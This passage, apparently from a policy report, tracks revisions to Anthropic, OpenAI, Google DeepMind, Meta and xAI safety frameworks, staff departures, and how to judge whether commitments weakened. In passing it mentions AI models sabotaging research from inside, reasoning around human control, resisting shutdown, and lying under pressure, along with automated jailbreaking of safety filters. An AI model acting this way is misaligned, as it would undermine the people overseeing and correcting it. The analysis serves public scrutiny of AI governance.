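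The last stage was rushed in places, even after a year. Anthropic set one of the Roadmap's goals on February 19, five days before publication, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Karnofsky would have preferred a somewhat lower capability threshold for requiring outside review of Risk Reports, and he attributes the high threshold partly to lack of time. In April, the Trust gained the power to request a review, which partly makes up for the high threshold.

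Karnofsky takes significant responsibility for the change, but he could not adopt it himself. If the current amendment procedure already applied in February 2026, Amodei and Kaplan must have jointly proposed to the board that the company drop the pause commitment. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Amodei was still defending the decision as necessary for flexibility that October.

Anthropic and Karnofsky, who drafted the rewrite, give somewhat different reasons for it. Anthropic cites ambiguous evidence about risk, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that a company could hardly meet alone. Karnofsky agrees about the political climate but says it was not new by then, and that the rewrite was mainly meant to correct design flaws. If politics was the obstacle, Anthropic might restore its commitment to pause once governments act, but Karnofsky thinks it was a mistake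 from the start to commit in advance to pausing alone.

Karnofsky led the revision that dropped the pause commitment. He had helped invent the general idea of such policies, so the loss of people who understood the policy cannot easily explain the change. But he joined Anthropic more than a year after it published its own policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. That is much firmer than he had in mind, and he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression it gave. Someone who had written that sentence, or joined the company because of it, might have fought harder to keep it.

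The personnel change that probably mattered most here was Karnofsky's arrival, rather than any departure. He came in with a settled view of the policy's purpose and was arguing for a rewrite within weeks. Kaplan had been the officer for only four months at that point. Outsiders can't tell whether McCandlish would have been less receptive, and any officer would have faced the difficulty of meeting ASL-4.

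### Who left, and what they had worked on

John Schulman left Anthropic in February 2025, half a year after he joined from OpenAI. He had no known part in the RSP, and it is probably a coincidence that he left in the month when Karnofsky began his push.

Two more people left shortly before version 3.0 of the RSP. Dylan Scandinaro, whose move to OpenAI became public on February 3, 2026, had no known part in drafting the policy. Mrinank Sharma, who led the safeguards research team, resigned later that month. He was the first author of the 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that screen users' prompts and Claude's answers. Anthropic developed them to comply with the RSP's ASL-3 deployment standard.

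Sharma's resignation shortly before the release is very unlikely to have led Anthropic to drop the pause commitment, because the new policy had been in drafting for a year. He may instead have resigned because he disliked the direction of the new policy, which staff had been debating internally.

Version 3.4 also kept the provision closest to his work, Anthropic's promise of filters at least as robust as its "initial Constitutional Classifiers". The related research continued too. One Roadmap goal was to build an in-house method of breaking through the biological and chemical weapons filters that would match everything outside participants found through the company's bug bounty, which pays people to report such weaknesses. Anthropic reports that it met the goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with bounties run between April and September.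 This is the company's own assessment, but it suggests that the team could continue its work without its former leader.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 attracted more attention. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) dates it to a few days before Amodei's September 12 essay on slowing the frontier. The website The State of AI reports that Coxon went public on a Tuesday, which would be September 8. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger of AI, and Hubinger kept his job. Both accounts describe Coxon as a researcher, and it is unclear whether he was involved with the RSP. He left two months after version 3.4, so his absence could affect only a later version.

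Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, moved from head of policy to head of public benefit in the spring of 2026. Neither post has a formal role in amending the RSP. In August, Mariano-Florentino Cuellar left the Long-Term Benefit Trust to become the company's first global affairs chief, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*.

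Anthropic presents this stability as a selling point. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, it says that its whole founding team, which includes McCandlish and Kaplan, is still in the leadership and that this is unusual for the industry, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article on the filing. Anthropic also warns investors in the prospectus that competitive pressure, rapid growth or the departure of senior executives could pull the company away from its mission.

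### Versions and people side by side

| Date | RSP version | Change in people | Bearing on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 19, 2023 | 1.0 takes effect | McCandlish becomes the first Responsible Scaling Officer at about this time | Oversees the initial implementation |
| October 15, 2024 | 2.0 takes effect | Kaplan succeeds McCandlish; Anthropic seeks a Head of Responsible Scaling | Officer's duties expand the same day |
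| January 2025 | 2.0 | Karnofsky joins | Begins pushing for version 3.0 in February |
| February 2025 | 2.0 | Schulman leaves | None known |
| March 31, 2025 | 2.1 takes effect | None known | |
| May 14, 2025 | 2.2 takes effect | None known | ASL-3 activated the same month |
| February 3, 2026 (announced) | 2.2 | Scandinaro leaves for OpenAI | None known |
| February 2026 | 2.2 | Sharma resigns | Had developed filters used for ASL-3 |
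| February 24, 2026 | 3.0 takes effect | None known | Karnofsky led the drafting |
| Spring 2026 | 3.0 to 3.3 | Clark moves from policy to public benefit | No formal role in amendments |
| April 2, 2026 | 3.1 takes effect | None known | |
| April 29, 2026 | 3.2 takes effect | None known | Trust gains powers over outside review |
| May 26, 2026 | 3.3 takes effect | None known | |
| July 8, 2026 | 3.4 takes effect | None known | |
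| August 4, 2026 | 3.4 | Cuellar leaves the Trust for an executive post | The board consults the Trust on amendments |
| About September 8, 2026 | 3.4 | Coxon resigns | Unclear |

Version 3.4 of the policy was the latest in August 2026. Anthropic revised it often in the first half of that year, so it may have issued another version since.

Version 3.0 took a year to draft, but version 3.1 came out 37 days after it. Anthropic says it made the changes in 3.1 after readers pointed out unclear wording in 3.0, so it must have drafted them within those five weeks. A resignation in the month before a small update could therefore affect its contents, but it could hardly affect a rewrite as large as 3.0. Sharma's resignation is the obvious candidate, but the main changes in 3.1 concerned the threshold for automated research and Anthropic's freedom to pause voluntarily, neither of which was his field.

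### Who decides now

Kaplan is the most recent Responsible Scaling Officer Anthropic has announced, and he was still chief science officer in October 2026, so he is probably still the Responsible Scaling Officer. The RSP refers to the officer only by title. Anthropic promises to maintain the position and to publish every change to the policy, but not to announce a new officer. It could therefore replace the officer, one of the two people who sign every Risk Report, without changing the RSP, and outsiders might not notice for some time.

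Version 3.0 changed what the officer and the chief executive decide together, and the changelog entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 list no change to the officer's duties. Before version 3.0, the two judged whether a model was safely below a threshold or, if it was not, whether the required safeguards were in place. Now they judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the risks are worth taking. An officer who wanted to stop a launch could once point to a missing safeguard, but must now persuade the chief executive that the risk is too great, except where Anthropic has kept a firm promise, as it has with ASL-3.

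Since February 2026, employees have been able to ask informally whether something might violate the policy, in addition to reporting breaches. This makes it harder for a weak officer to hide a problem, but it does little to help a strong officer who is losing an argument with the chief executive.

The new rules may already have had a serious test. In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP shortly before its stock market listing. Techkoll is a weak source, since the article is AI-written and relies on the headline and opening lines of a Financial Times story. The article also reports that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, has criticized Anthropic for racing toward AI that can build itself, so the provisions on automated research are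 the most likely candidate for the activated part. If Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses the automated research threshold, it must obtain an outside review of any Risk Report on the model that it publishes with significant redactions. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each declare that the redactions are significant, so the officer could trigger the review without the chief executive's agreement.

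## Safety leadership at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, are too few to show whether turnover in safety leadership is linked to policy revisions, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also rewrote their frameworks between 2024 and 2026. Google DeepMind had little known turnover, Meta rebuilt its AI organization between versions, and xAI lost several of its safety leads. The comparisons are rough because each company discloses little about who is responsible for its framework.

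### Google DeepMind: four versions and a partly stable group

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called it exploratory in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* and credited the company's Frontier Safety Team with coordinating it. The framework is based on Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to help cause severe harm. When tests show a model approaching one of these levels, the company is supposed to apply a plan for securing the model and preventing misuse.

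Version 2.0 followed on February 4, 2025, and its authorship is unusually well documented. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) credits five people with developing it: Lewis Ho, Celine Smith, Claudia van der Salm, Joslyn Barnhart and Rohin Shah. They worked under nine leaders, including Dragan, King, Dafoe and the chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The post also thanks 33 other contributors. Some of them may only have commented on a draft, but with that many people involved, Google DeepMind would probably lose less knowledge from one resignation than OpenAI lost when Robinson resigned.

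Flynn, King and Dragan announced version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework on September 22, 2025, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.1 came out on April 17, 2026, and the company's *Frontier Safety* page still listed it as the latest in July 2026. The company announced version 3.1 by adding a short passage to the 2025 post, which kept its original byline. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, notes that version 3.1 was the first released without a press release.

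Dragan and King signed the announcements of versions 1.0 and 3.0 and were among the leaders of version 2.0, so at least two senior people stayed with the framework for 16 months and two revisions. Flynn, who signed in 2025, had been one of the nine leaders of version 2.0. Dafoe did not sign in 2025, but that is no evidence that he had left. The 2025 revisions are therefore a reasonable example of policy change without turnover among the leaders. However, Google DeepMind has not said who drafted versions 3.0 and 3.1, so it is unclear whether the five drafters stayed, and version 3.1 could have had entirely different authors.

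Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminals for models that reach the biological, cyber or manipulation thresholds. It also adds Tracked Capability Levels, which are meant to catch less extreme dangers earlier. But a model's ability to reason its way around human control, previously a Critical level on an exploratory basis, is now a Tracked one. Models at Tracked levels need a risk assessment but no safety case.

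Google DeepMind may also accept weaker security than it recommends if its protection matches what other developers give to similar models. The reasoning resembles Anthropic's main argument for dropping the pause commitment. Google DeepMind was making a version of that argument by February 2025, when it wrote that one developer's security measures are worth much less unless the others adopt them too. Dragan, King and Dafoe were all leading the framework at the time. So a developer can make its promises depend on what its competitors do while the people who introduced those promises are still in charge.

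Version 3.1 also has a new three-sentence section on governance. In it, Google DeepMind says it has clearly allocated responsibility for risks "across all levels of the organization", but it does not say to whom. The outside analysis calls the section thin. Elsewhere in the framework, an "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. The framework does not identify the people who make that decision, so Google could replace all of them without revising it.

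### Meta: a new organization and a new framework

In May 2024, Meta, which makes the Llama and Muse models, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that AI companies made around a summit in Seoul. It published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 to meet them. The framework covers only future Meta models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a comparison of company policies, dates version 1.1 of the framework to July 14, 2025.

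Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to the Frontier AI Framework, on April 8, 2026, alongside a safety report on a new model, Muse Spark. The new framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control (people no longer being able to direct or stop an AI system). Its cover reads "Version 2", probably because Meta counts the Frontier AI Framework as version 1, though the label could also mean a second edition of the new text.

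Between the two frameworks, Meta rebuilt its AI organization. According to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), the poor reception of Llama 4 in the spring of 2025 prompted chief executive Mark Zuckerberg to start again with new people. Kan and colleagues regard Meta's $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI, a data company, as the price of hiring Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, and the best staff of its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab.

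The rebuilding was probably under way when version 1.1 came out, but it had hardly had time to affect the text. The new management had almost nine months to shape the 2026 framework, which Meta calls "significantly updated and more rigorous". This description is weak evidence, since a company is unlikely to call its own revision laxer, but the inclusion of loss of control is at least consistent with it.

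Meta is therefore a possible case of large-scale turnover followed by a stricter framework. The recruits from Scale's lab had tested models professionally, and their involvement could explain why the new version was stricter. At Anthropic, Karnofsky's arrival similarly mattered more than anyone's departure. But Meta published the announcement without a byline, and accounts of the reorganization focus on pay, computing power and star researchers, so it is a guess that the recruits had any part in the framework.

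The blog *The Meta AI Trajectory*, a weak source, reports that Meta laid off about 8,000 employees, roughly a tenth of its workforce, on May 20, 2026, and regrouped teams into small units under Meta Superintelligence Labs, its new AI division. These changes came too late to influence the framework's text, but they may have affected how Meta applies it if the cuts included people who run the framework's tests.

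### xAI: a small team and several exits

xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, published a draft Risk Management Framework on February 10 and promised an updated version within three months. In a copy dated ten days later, xAI (2025) proposed limits on how well its models might score on tests of dangerous knowledge, though most of the numbers were placeholders such as "X%". It planned to put one "risk owner" in charge of each of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

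xAI (2025) released the finished framework on August 20, about three months late. It kept two firm numbers. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. The second limit is loose, since a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass.

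xAI's August policy weakened some commitments from its February draft. In the draft, xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately if it learned of an imminent catastrophe, but in August it wrote only that it might do so if it judged this warranted. It also dropped the three areas for risk owners. No safety lead is known to have left xAI between the two versions.

The next version, from xAI (2025), is dated December 30 and renamed the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. xAI wrote it to comply with a Californian law on AI transparency. The company kept both numbers and made risk owners responsible for periodic audits, but still didn't name any of the owners. Six months later, on June 30, xAI (2026) replaced the numbers and audits with a general procedure that borrows its terms from the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers. xAI now promises a full risk assessment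 at least once a year, and it has added harmful manipulation to its risks and state-backed attackers to the threats its security should consider.

For most of 2025, xAI's team for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three members, according to two people who spoke to The Washington Post. The Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* compares this with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. X, Musk's social network, had its own safety staff, so the figure does not cover everyone who worked on Grok's risks. But if the figure is roughly right, the framework must have depended on very few people. The Independent repeats it and adds that xAI said it was trying to hire more safety experts when it promised to stop Grok from making sexualized images of real people where the law forbids them.

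Several safety staff left xAI between the August framework and the June 2026 version. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* names Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work on the later stages of training; and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behavior. Mu has the clearest connection to the framework, because his farewell post on X listed xAI's first official Risk Management Framework among his team's milestones.

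Intelligibberish, another weak source, dates the three exits to some weeks before the scandal over Grok's sexualized images, which broke around the turn of the year. Other accounts put them in the same week of February 2026 as Jimmy Ba's more prominent resignation. *Half of xAI's founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Ba, a cofounder who led research and safety, announced on February 10 that he was leaving. If the earlier date is right, xAI may have finished its December version without Mu. On either date, Mu and Ba had both left by the time the numbers and audits disappeared.

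Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, an engineer, is suing xAI over his dismissal in September 2025. He alleges that he had repeatedly complained about safety and was about to present his concerns to the company's leadership. The report does not connect him with the framework.

Musk said that some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Former employees told The Verge that xAI had effectively no safety standards, and one claimed that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Musk responded to the claim that xAI had dissolved its safety team by saying that safety was everyone's job and that separate safety departments were often fake, according to *Everyone's job is safety* (2026), a news item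 from the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. His response sounds more like a defense of having no safety department than a denial that the team was dissolved.

Of the three companies, xAI comes closest to the pattern in which safety leaders leave and commitments then weaken, but there are two other possible explanations. xAI rewrote the whole document in European terms in June and may have dropped the numbers in the process, although European law hardly required this. And if Musk did think of safety measures as censorship, that view could have driven staff out and loosened the policy without either causing the other. xAI also softened its text between February and August 2025, before any of the known exits.

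### Versions and known changes side by side

| Company | Version and date | People publicly linked to it | Known change in the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.0, May 17, 2024 | Dragan, King and Dafoe | First version |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0, February 4, 2025 | Five drafters and nine leaders | None known |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0, September 22, 2025 | Flynn, King and Dragan | None known |
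| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 17, 2026 | None known | None known |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | None known | First version |
| Meta | 1.1, July 14, 2025 | None known | AI organization probably being rebuilt |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 8, 2026 | None known | Wang and staff from Scale AI arrive |
| xAI | Drafts, February 10 and 20, 2025 | None known | First version |
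| xAI | August 20, 2025 | Mu, as leader of the safety team | None known |
| xAI | December 30, 2025 | None known | Kim dismissed; Stark, Mu and Chen may have left |
| xAI | June 30, 2026 | None known | Ba, Stark, Mu and Chen have left |

### Who is responsible, and what outsiders cannot find out

Where the table lists "None known", a departure may have gone unreported. Anthropic has announced both of its Responsible Scaling Officers, but Google DeepMind refers only to a "governance function" and xAI to "risk owners". Neither company's framework requires it to tell anyone if a person in one of these roles resigns.

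Outsiders learn of a departure mainly when the person posts a farewell, files a lawsuit or talks to a reporter. This might make xAI look more turbulent, and Google DeepMind more stable, than full records would show. Reporters follow Musk's cofounders closely, but a manager at Google who moved from safety reviews to another product might attract no attention. There is good evidence of stability at Google DeepMind only for the few people who are named repeatedly in public sources.

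It is also unclear when work on most of these versions began. xAI gives the best hint, because it published a draft six months before the finished text.

New laws have not filled the gap so far. xAI wrote its December 2025 version to satisfy California law and used European terms in the next one, but named nobody in either. There is no obvious practical obstacle to naming drafters, since Google DeepMind credited its own by name in February 2025, though it has not done so in the two versions since.

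## How to tell whether a revision weakened a commitment

Companies seldom call their own revisions less strict. Meta called its 2026 framework more rigorous, and Anthropic called the changes in version 3.1 of its RSP "mostly clarificatory". A reader has to know what changed before asking whether a departure weakened a framework, and the most reliable way to find out is to compare the old and new texts.

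### Comparing two versions

To check whether a revision weakened a commitment, a reader can list every promise in the older text, including those in footnotes, tables and appendices, and look for each one in the newer text. A reader who starts from the newer text will see what the company added but may miss what it removed. Once every old promise is matched or marked missing, the reader can check the newer text for new promises.

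If a promise is missing from a revised policy, the company may only have moved it to another document. OpenAI has had two governing documents since May 2026 and warns that they may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, as Williams and Freund note. If the promise turns up elsewhere, comparing the two versions can show whether it was weakened, because a rule can lose force when a company moves it from a safety framework to a usage policy.

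Then compare each pair on seven points.

| Point | Question for both texts | Example of a weaker answer |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | How capable must a model be before the rule applies? | A higher level of capability |
| Required safeguard | What must the company do at that point? | Report the danger instead of stopping |
| Scope | Which models, dangers and attackers does the rule cover? | Fewer kinds of attacker |
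| Binding force | Must the company do it, or does it only aim to? Are there exceptions? | "Will" becomes "aim to" |
| Decision-maker | Who judges whether the company has met the rule? | Executives decide instead of the board |
| Outside check | Who outside the company can examine the judgment? | No more notice to a government |
| Publicity | What must the company publish, and when? | A summary instead of a report |

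A reader can mark each point as stronger, weaker, moved or unclear, and leave it blank if nothing changed. One provision can get several marks. Many marks will be "unclear" because companies often replace a number with a judgment, and nobody can say in advance how strictly they will judge.

Adding the marks into a score would be misleading. The total would depend on how finely the reader had divided the text, and gaining five small promises to publish things would outweigh losing one promise to stop training. If a company has rewritten its framework so thoroughly that few lines match, the reader can work out what each version would require the company to do if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

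### OpenAI's framework of April 2025

OpenAI's first framework, the December 2023 beta, tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act and survive without human help. Version 2 tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also created a lower tier called Research Categories, for which it promises to study the danger and develop tests but in most cases sets no threshold.

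OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said it would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and watch for violations after release, according to Fortune. This change is marked "moved", but also "weaker" on the required safeguard, because a high persuasion rating could once hold back a release, whereas terms of service only work once people are using the model.

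OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger are that the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A slow shift in public opinion caused by persuasive chatbots might well fail these tests. But OpenAI introduced the criteria, modeled partly on Meta's framework from two months earlier, in the same revision that removed persuasion. They explain the removal but don't show that persuasion had become less dangerous.

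OpenAI made nuclear and radiological weapons a Research Category, which weakened the commitment on thresholds. It also split autonomy into parts. Self-improvement kept its own thresholds, but a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown became a Research Category, where the only response listed is to promote it to a tracked category. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction, also became a Research Category, but with a firmer response. If a model with this ability is also rated High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI must prepare a report on safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, calls the new treatment of misbehavior during internal use "much better" than the single sentence in the old text. The revision was therefore weaker on some parts of autonomy and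 stronger on others, so a single verdict on autonomy would be misleading.

The release rule changed less than it might seem. The old limit of "medium" risk applied to a model's rating after safeguards, so a highly capable model could already qualify for release if its safeguards brought the rating down to medium. Both versions let OpenAI release a dangerous model that it had made safe enough. Version 2 replaced the named rating with the phrase "sufficiently minimize", and the forum post objects that the sections on safeguards mostly lack any stated level of assurance, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The change in binding force seems best rated "unclear", leaning toward weaker.

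The testing rules are harder still to judge. OpenAI argued that because it now released models more often, it needed faster evaluations, mostly automated, with occasional deeper studies to check them. Automated tests can cover more models and more versions of each, but they are probably worse at finding what a biologist might discover in several weeks with one model. The Decoder noted that the revision followed reports of much shorter safety reviews at OpenAI, and quoted Johannes Heidecke as saying that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". The reports of shorter reviews concern practice and belong in a separate column from changes to the policy text. The new Safeguards Reports strengthen the evidence requirements.

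The clause on competitors is fairly clearly less binding. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune reported that the clause could apply even to models at the Critical level. The conditions matter, particularly the public acknowledgment, because outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI had used the clause, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

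### A narrower promise in RSP version 2.2

Anthropic's May 2025 revision is a much simpler case, with one substantive change. The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft by most attackers. In version 2.1, Anthropic listed employees among those attackers and said in a footnote that it would mitigate "most insider risk", excluding only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

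Version 2.2 still lists "internal employees" in the main text, so a reader who compared only the main text would find no change. But Anthropic rewrote the footnote so that the standard covers only "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from people who have no access to the systems that process model weights. Anyone who has standing access, or can request it for a limited time, now counts as a sophisticated insider and falls outside the standard. This weakens the commitment by narrowing its scope, and the employees it no longer covers are those best placed to steal a model.

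Anthropic explained the change in its changelog. It said the biological danger behind ASL-3 comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to result from a method of getting past the filters than from theft. It also said few employees could steal a model. For automated research, Anthropic worried more about AI systems sabotaging its work from inside than about theft.

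Anthropic's argument is reasonable but has a gap. The standard still covers criminal groups and corporate spies, and the obvious way for them to get a model is to recruit someone with access. A single thief could also publish the weights, after which no filter would protect anyone. But even without this gap, the revision would still be marked "weaker", because a company can have good reasons to promise less. The mark should also carry a note about timing, because Anthropic activated ASL-3 the same month and so narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it.

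### The escape clause and the end of the pause commitment

Karnofsky led the drafting of Version 3.0, the revision that critics most often cite as a broken promise. How much of its promise Anthropic broke depends on an exception in earlier versions that few people noticed.

In the first RSP, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund cite the policy's example of a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, when Anthropic's own AI could help to stop it. Version 2.0, of October 2024, widened the exception to cover cases where another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".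 In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

The widened clause was in a footnote to the rule on amending the policy, and the changelog for version 2.0 has no entry for it. The policy's opening described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many readers understandably took the commitment to be unconditional.

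Anthropic's promise to pause had been conditional since at least 2024, but version 3.0 made it less binding by reversing the burden of proof. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to pause by default and needed a particular event to justify continuing. Under version 3.0, it may proceed by default and must delay only if it has a clear lead or if every serious competitor can show strong safety measures.

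Suppose Anthropic trains a model that can double the pace of AI research, several rivals are close behind with poor safeguards, and Anthropic cannot yet protect the model from government hackers. Under version 2.2, it would have had to hold the model back or invoke the footnote and openly lower its requirements. Under version 3.0, it must describe the danger in a Risk Report and explain why it is going ahead, but it does not have to stop.

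The security requirement in this example changed too. Version 2.2 made the ASL-4 security standard, meant to stop theft by states, the minimum for models that dramatically speed up AI research. Version 3.0 lists the same level as RAND SL4, the fourth security level on a scale from the research organization RAND, but only in the column of recommendations for the whole industry, which makes it less binding. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic had never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards before dropping this minimum.

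### What Anthropic added and removed in version 3.0

Anthropic offered new promises alongside the ones it dropped. The table marks the main changes from version 2.2.

| Provision | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause when safeguards are not ready | Required, with the escape clause | Delay required only in two competitive situations | Weaker: binding force |
| Protection against theft by states | Minimum for the highest AI research threshold | Recommendation to the industry | Weaker: binding force |
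| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower at the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at the old upper level | Weaker: threshold |
| ASL-3 protections against biological and chemical weapons | Required, with the escape clause | Kept whatever competitors do | Stronger: binding force |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons; cyberattacks | Nuclear and radiological weapons covered; cyberattacks under assessment | Absent | Weaker: scope |
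| Account of risk | Summaries when Anthropic deploys a model | Risk Report every three to six months, also covering the riskiest internal models | Stronger: scope and publicity |
| Outside review | Expert advice and a yearly check on procedure | Both kinds of input continue, plus public review of some Risk Reports | Stronger: outside check |
| Decisions that rest on comparison with rivals | Board approves any change to the policy and consults the Trust | Board and Trust must both approve the Risk Report | Stronger: decision-maker |
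| Telling the board and the Trust | Before going ahead | Promptly after approval | Weaker: decision-maker |
| Notice to the US government | When a model needs more than ASL-2 | Absent | Weaker, or moved |
| Practice for emergencies | Procedures and exercises, including for a pause | Absent | Weaker: required safeguard |

The lower of the old automated research thresholds required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement, although Williams and Freund expect that Risk Reports may include some of the same analysis. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the threshold.

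Anthropic did not explain why it dropped cyberattacks. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to doubt that cyberattacks could cause a catastrophe, but about six months later OpenAI rated a model Critical in cybersecurity for the first time.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review only for a heavily redacted report on a model above the automated research threshold. It can therefore avoid the review by staying below the threshold or by publishing more of the report. Publishing more is harmless, and allowing that option is perhaps the rule's best feature. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may criticize it publicly as long as they keep confidential details private.

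The Frontier Safety Roadmap replaced the unwritten requirements for higher levels, such as ASL-4, with goals that are more concrete but less binding. Anthropic planned unconventional security research projects. It also planned to keep records of all critical AI development work, which its own systems would search for suspicious behavior by people or models. It said it would try not to lower a goal simply because it had missed it.

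### GovAI's verdict and the critics'

Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to version 3.0 because they feared that without the pause commitment Anthropic was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a famous promise can expect scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, but one that publishes a report admitting high risk and then deploys anyway may attract less. A real pause would also have been a credible warning to governments. They also worried that other developers would cite Anthropic's change to weaken their own rules without adding any transparency.

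On closer reading they became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind if it had to pause, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last, since the escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. They also valued the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, particularly for covering internal models, but noted that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework".

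Williams and Freund describe critics who lost trust in Anthropic's commitments as a whole. These critics think Anthropic let people believe in a binding pause, benefited from that belief and then pointed to an exception that few had known about. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct the impression. They also report that people still dispute how strong the commitment was, and that some argue it was stronger than Anthropic's defenders now suggest.

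Both sides would accept most of the marks in the table. They disagree about what effect the pause commitment had without being used. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and if they are right, little was lost by giving up the promise. But the threat of a pause may still have made departments cooperate on the ASL-3 safeguards, as Karnofsky himself believes it did. If so, the loss is larger, and will show up in how quickly Anthropic builds its next safeguards rather than in any single release.

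The case for version 3.0 also rests partly on a prediction. Anthropic gave up the commitment before it had been tested, writing that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead, had "not yet arisen".

### Mistakes in reading a revision

Shorter or vaguer rules are not always weaker. In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced a detailed list of ASL-3 controls with general criteria for what the controls had to achieve. It also dropped a rule to spend 1 percent of a model's training compute on drawing out its abilities during tests, and promised to match the effort that real attackers would make. Matching a determined attacker could take far more than 1 percent. But an outsider could in principle check the percentage, and now has to trust Anthropic's judgment of how much effort an attacker would make. The right marks are "unclear" for the strength of the safeguard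 and "weaker" for how well outsiders can check it.

Deletions are easy to miss when a policy is fully rewritten. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to exercises for pausing training, for a security breach involving model weights, and for a serious failure of its filters. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. The first exercise made less sense once the policy no longer included the pause, but the other two dangers remained. Anthropic may still run such exercises, but it no longer publicly promises to. The version 3.0 changelog calls the revision a rewrite and refers readers to a summary elsewhere, so finding what is missing requires comparing the versions line by line.

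Small changes of wording can also weaken a commitment. Version 3.0 called for "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each Risk Report. By version 3.4, Anthropic promised only to solicit "comprehensive internal feedback". The change probably came in version 3.1, whose changelog mentions internal feedback among its mostly clarifying edits. Under the newer wording, someone who helped draft a report could also review it. A text-comparison tool will catch this kind of change, but a reader relying on the changelog probably won't.

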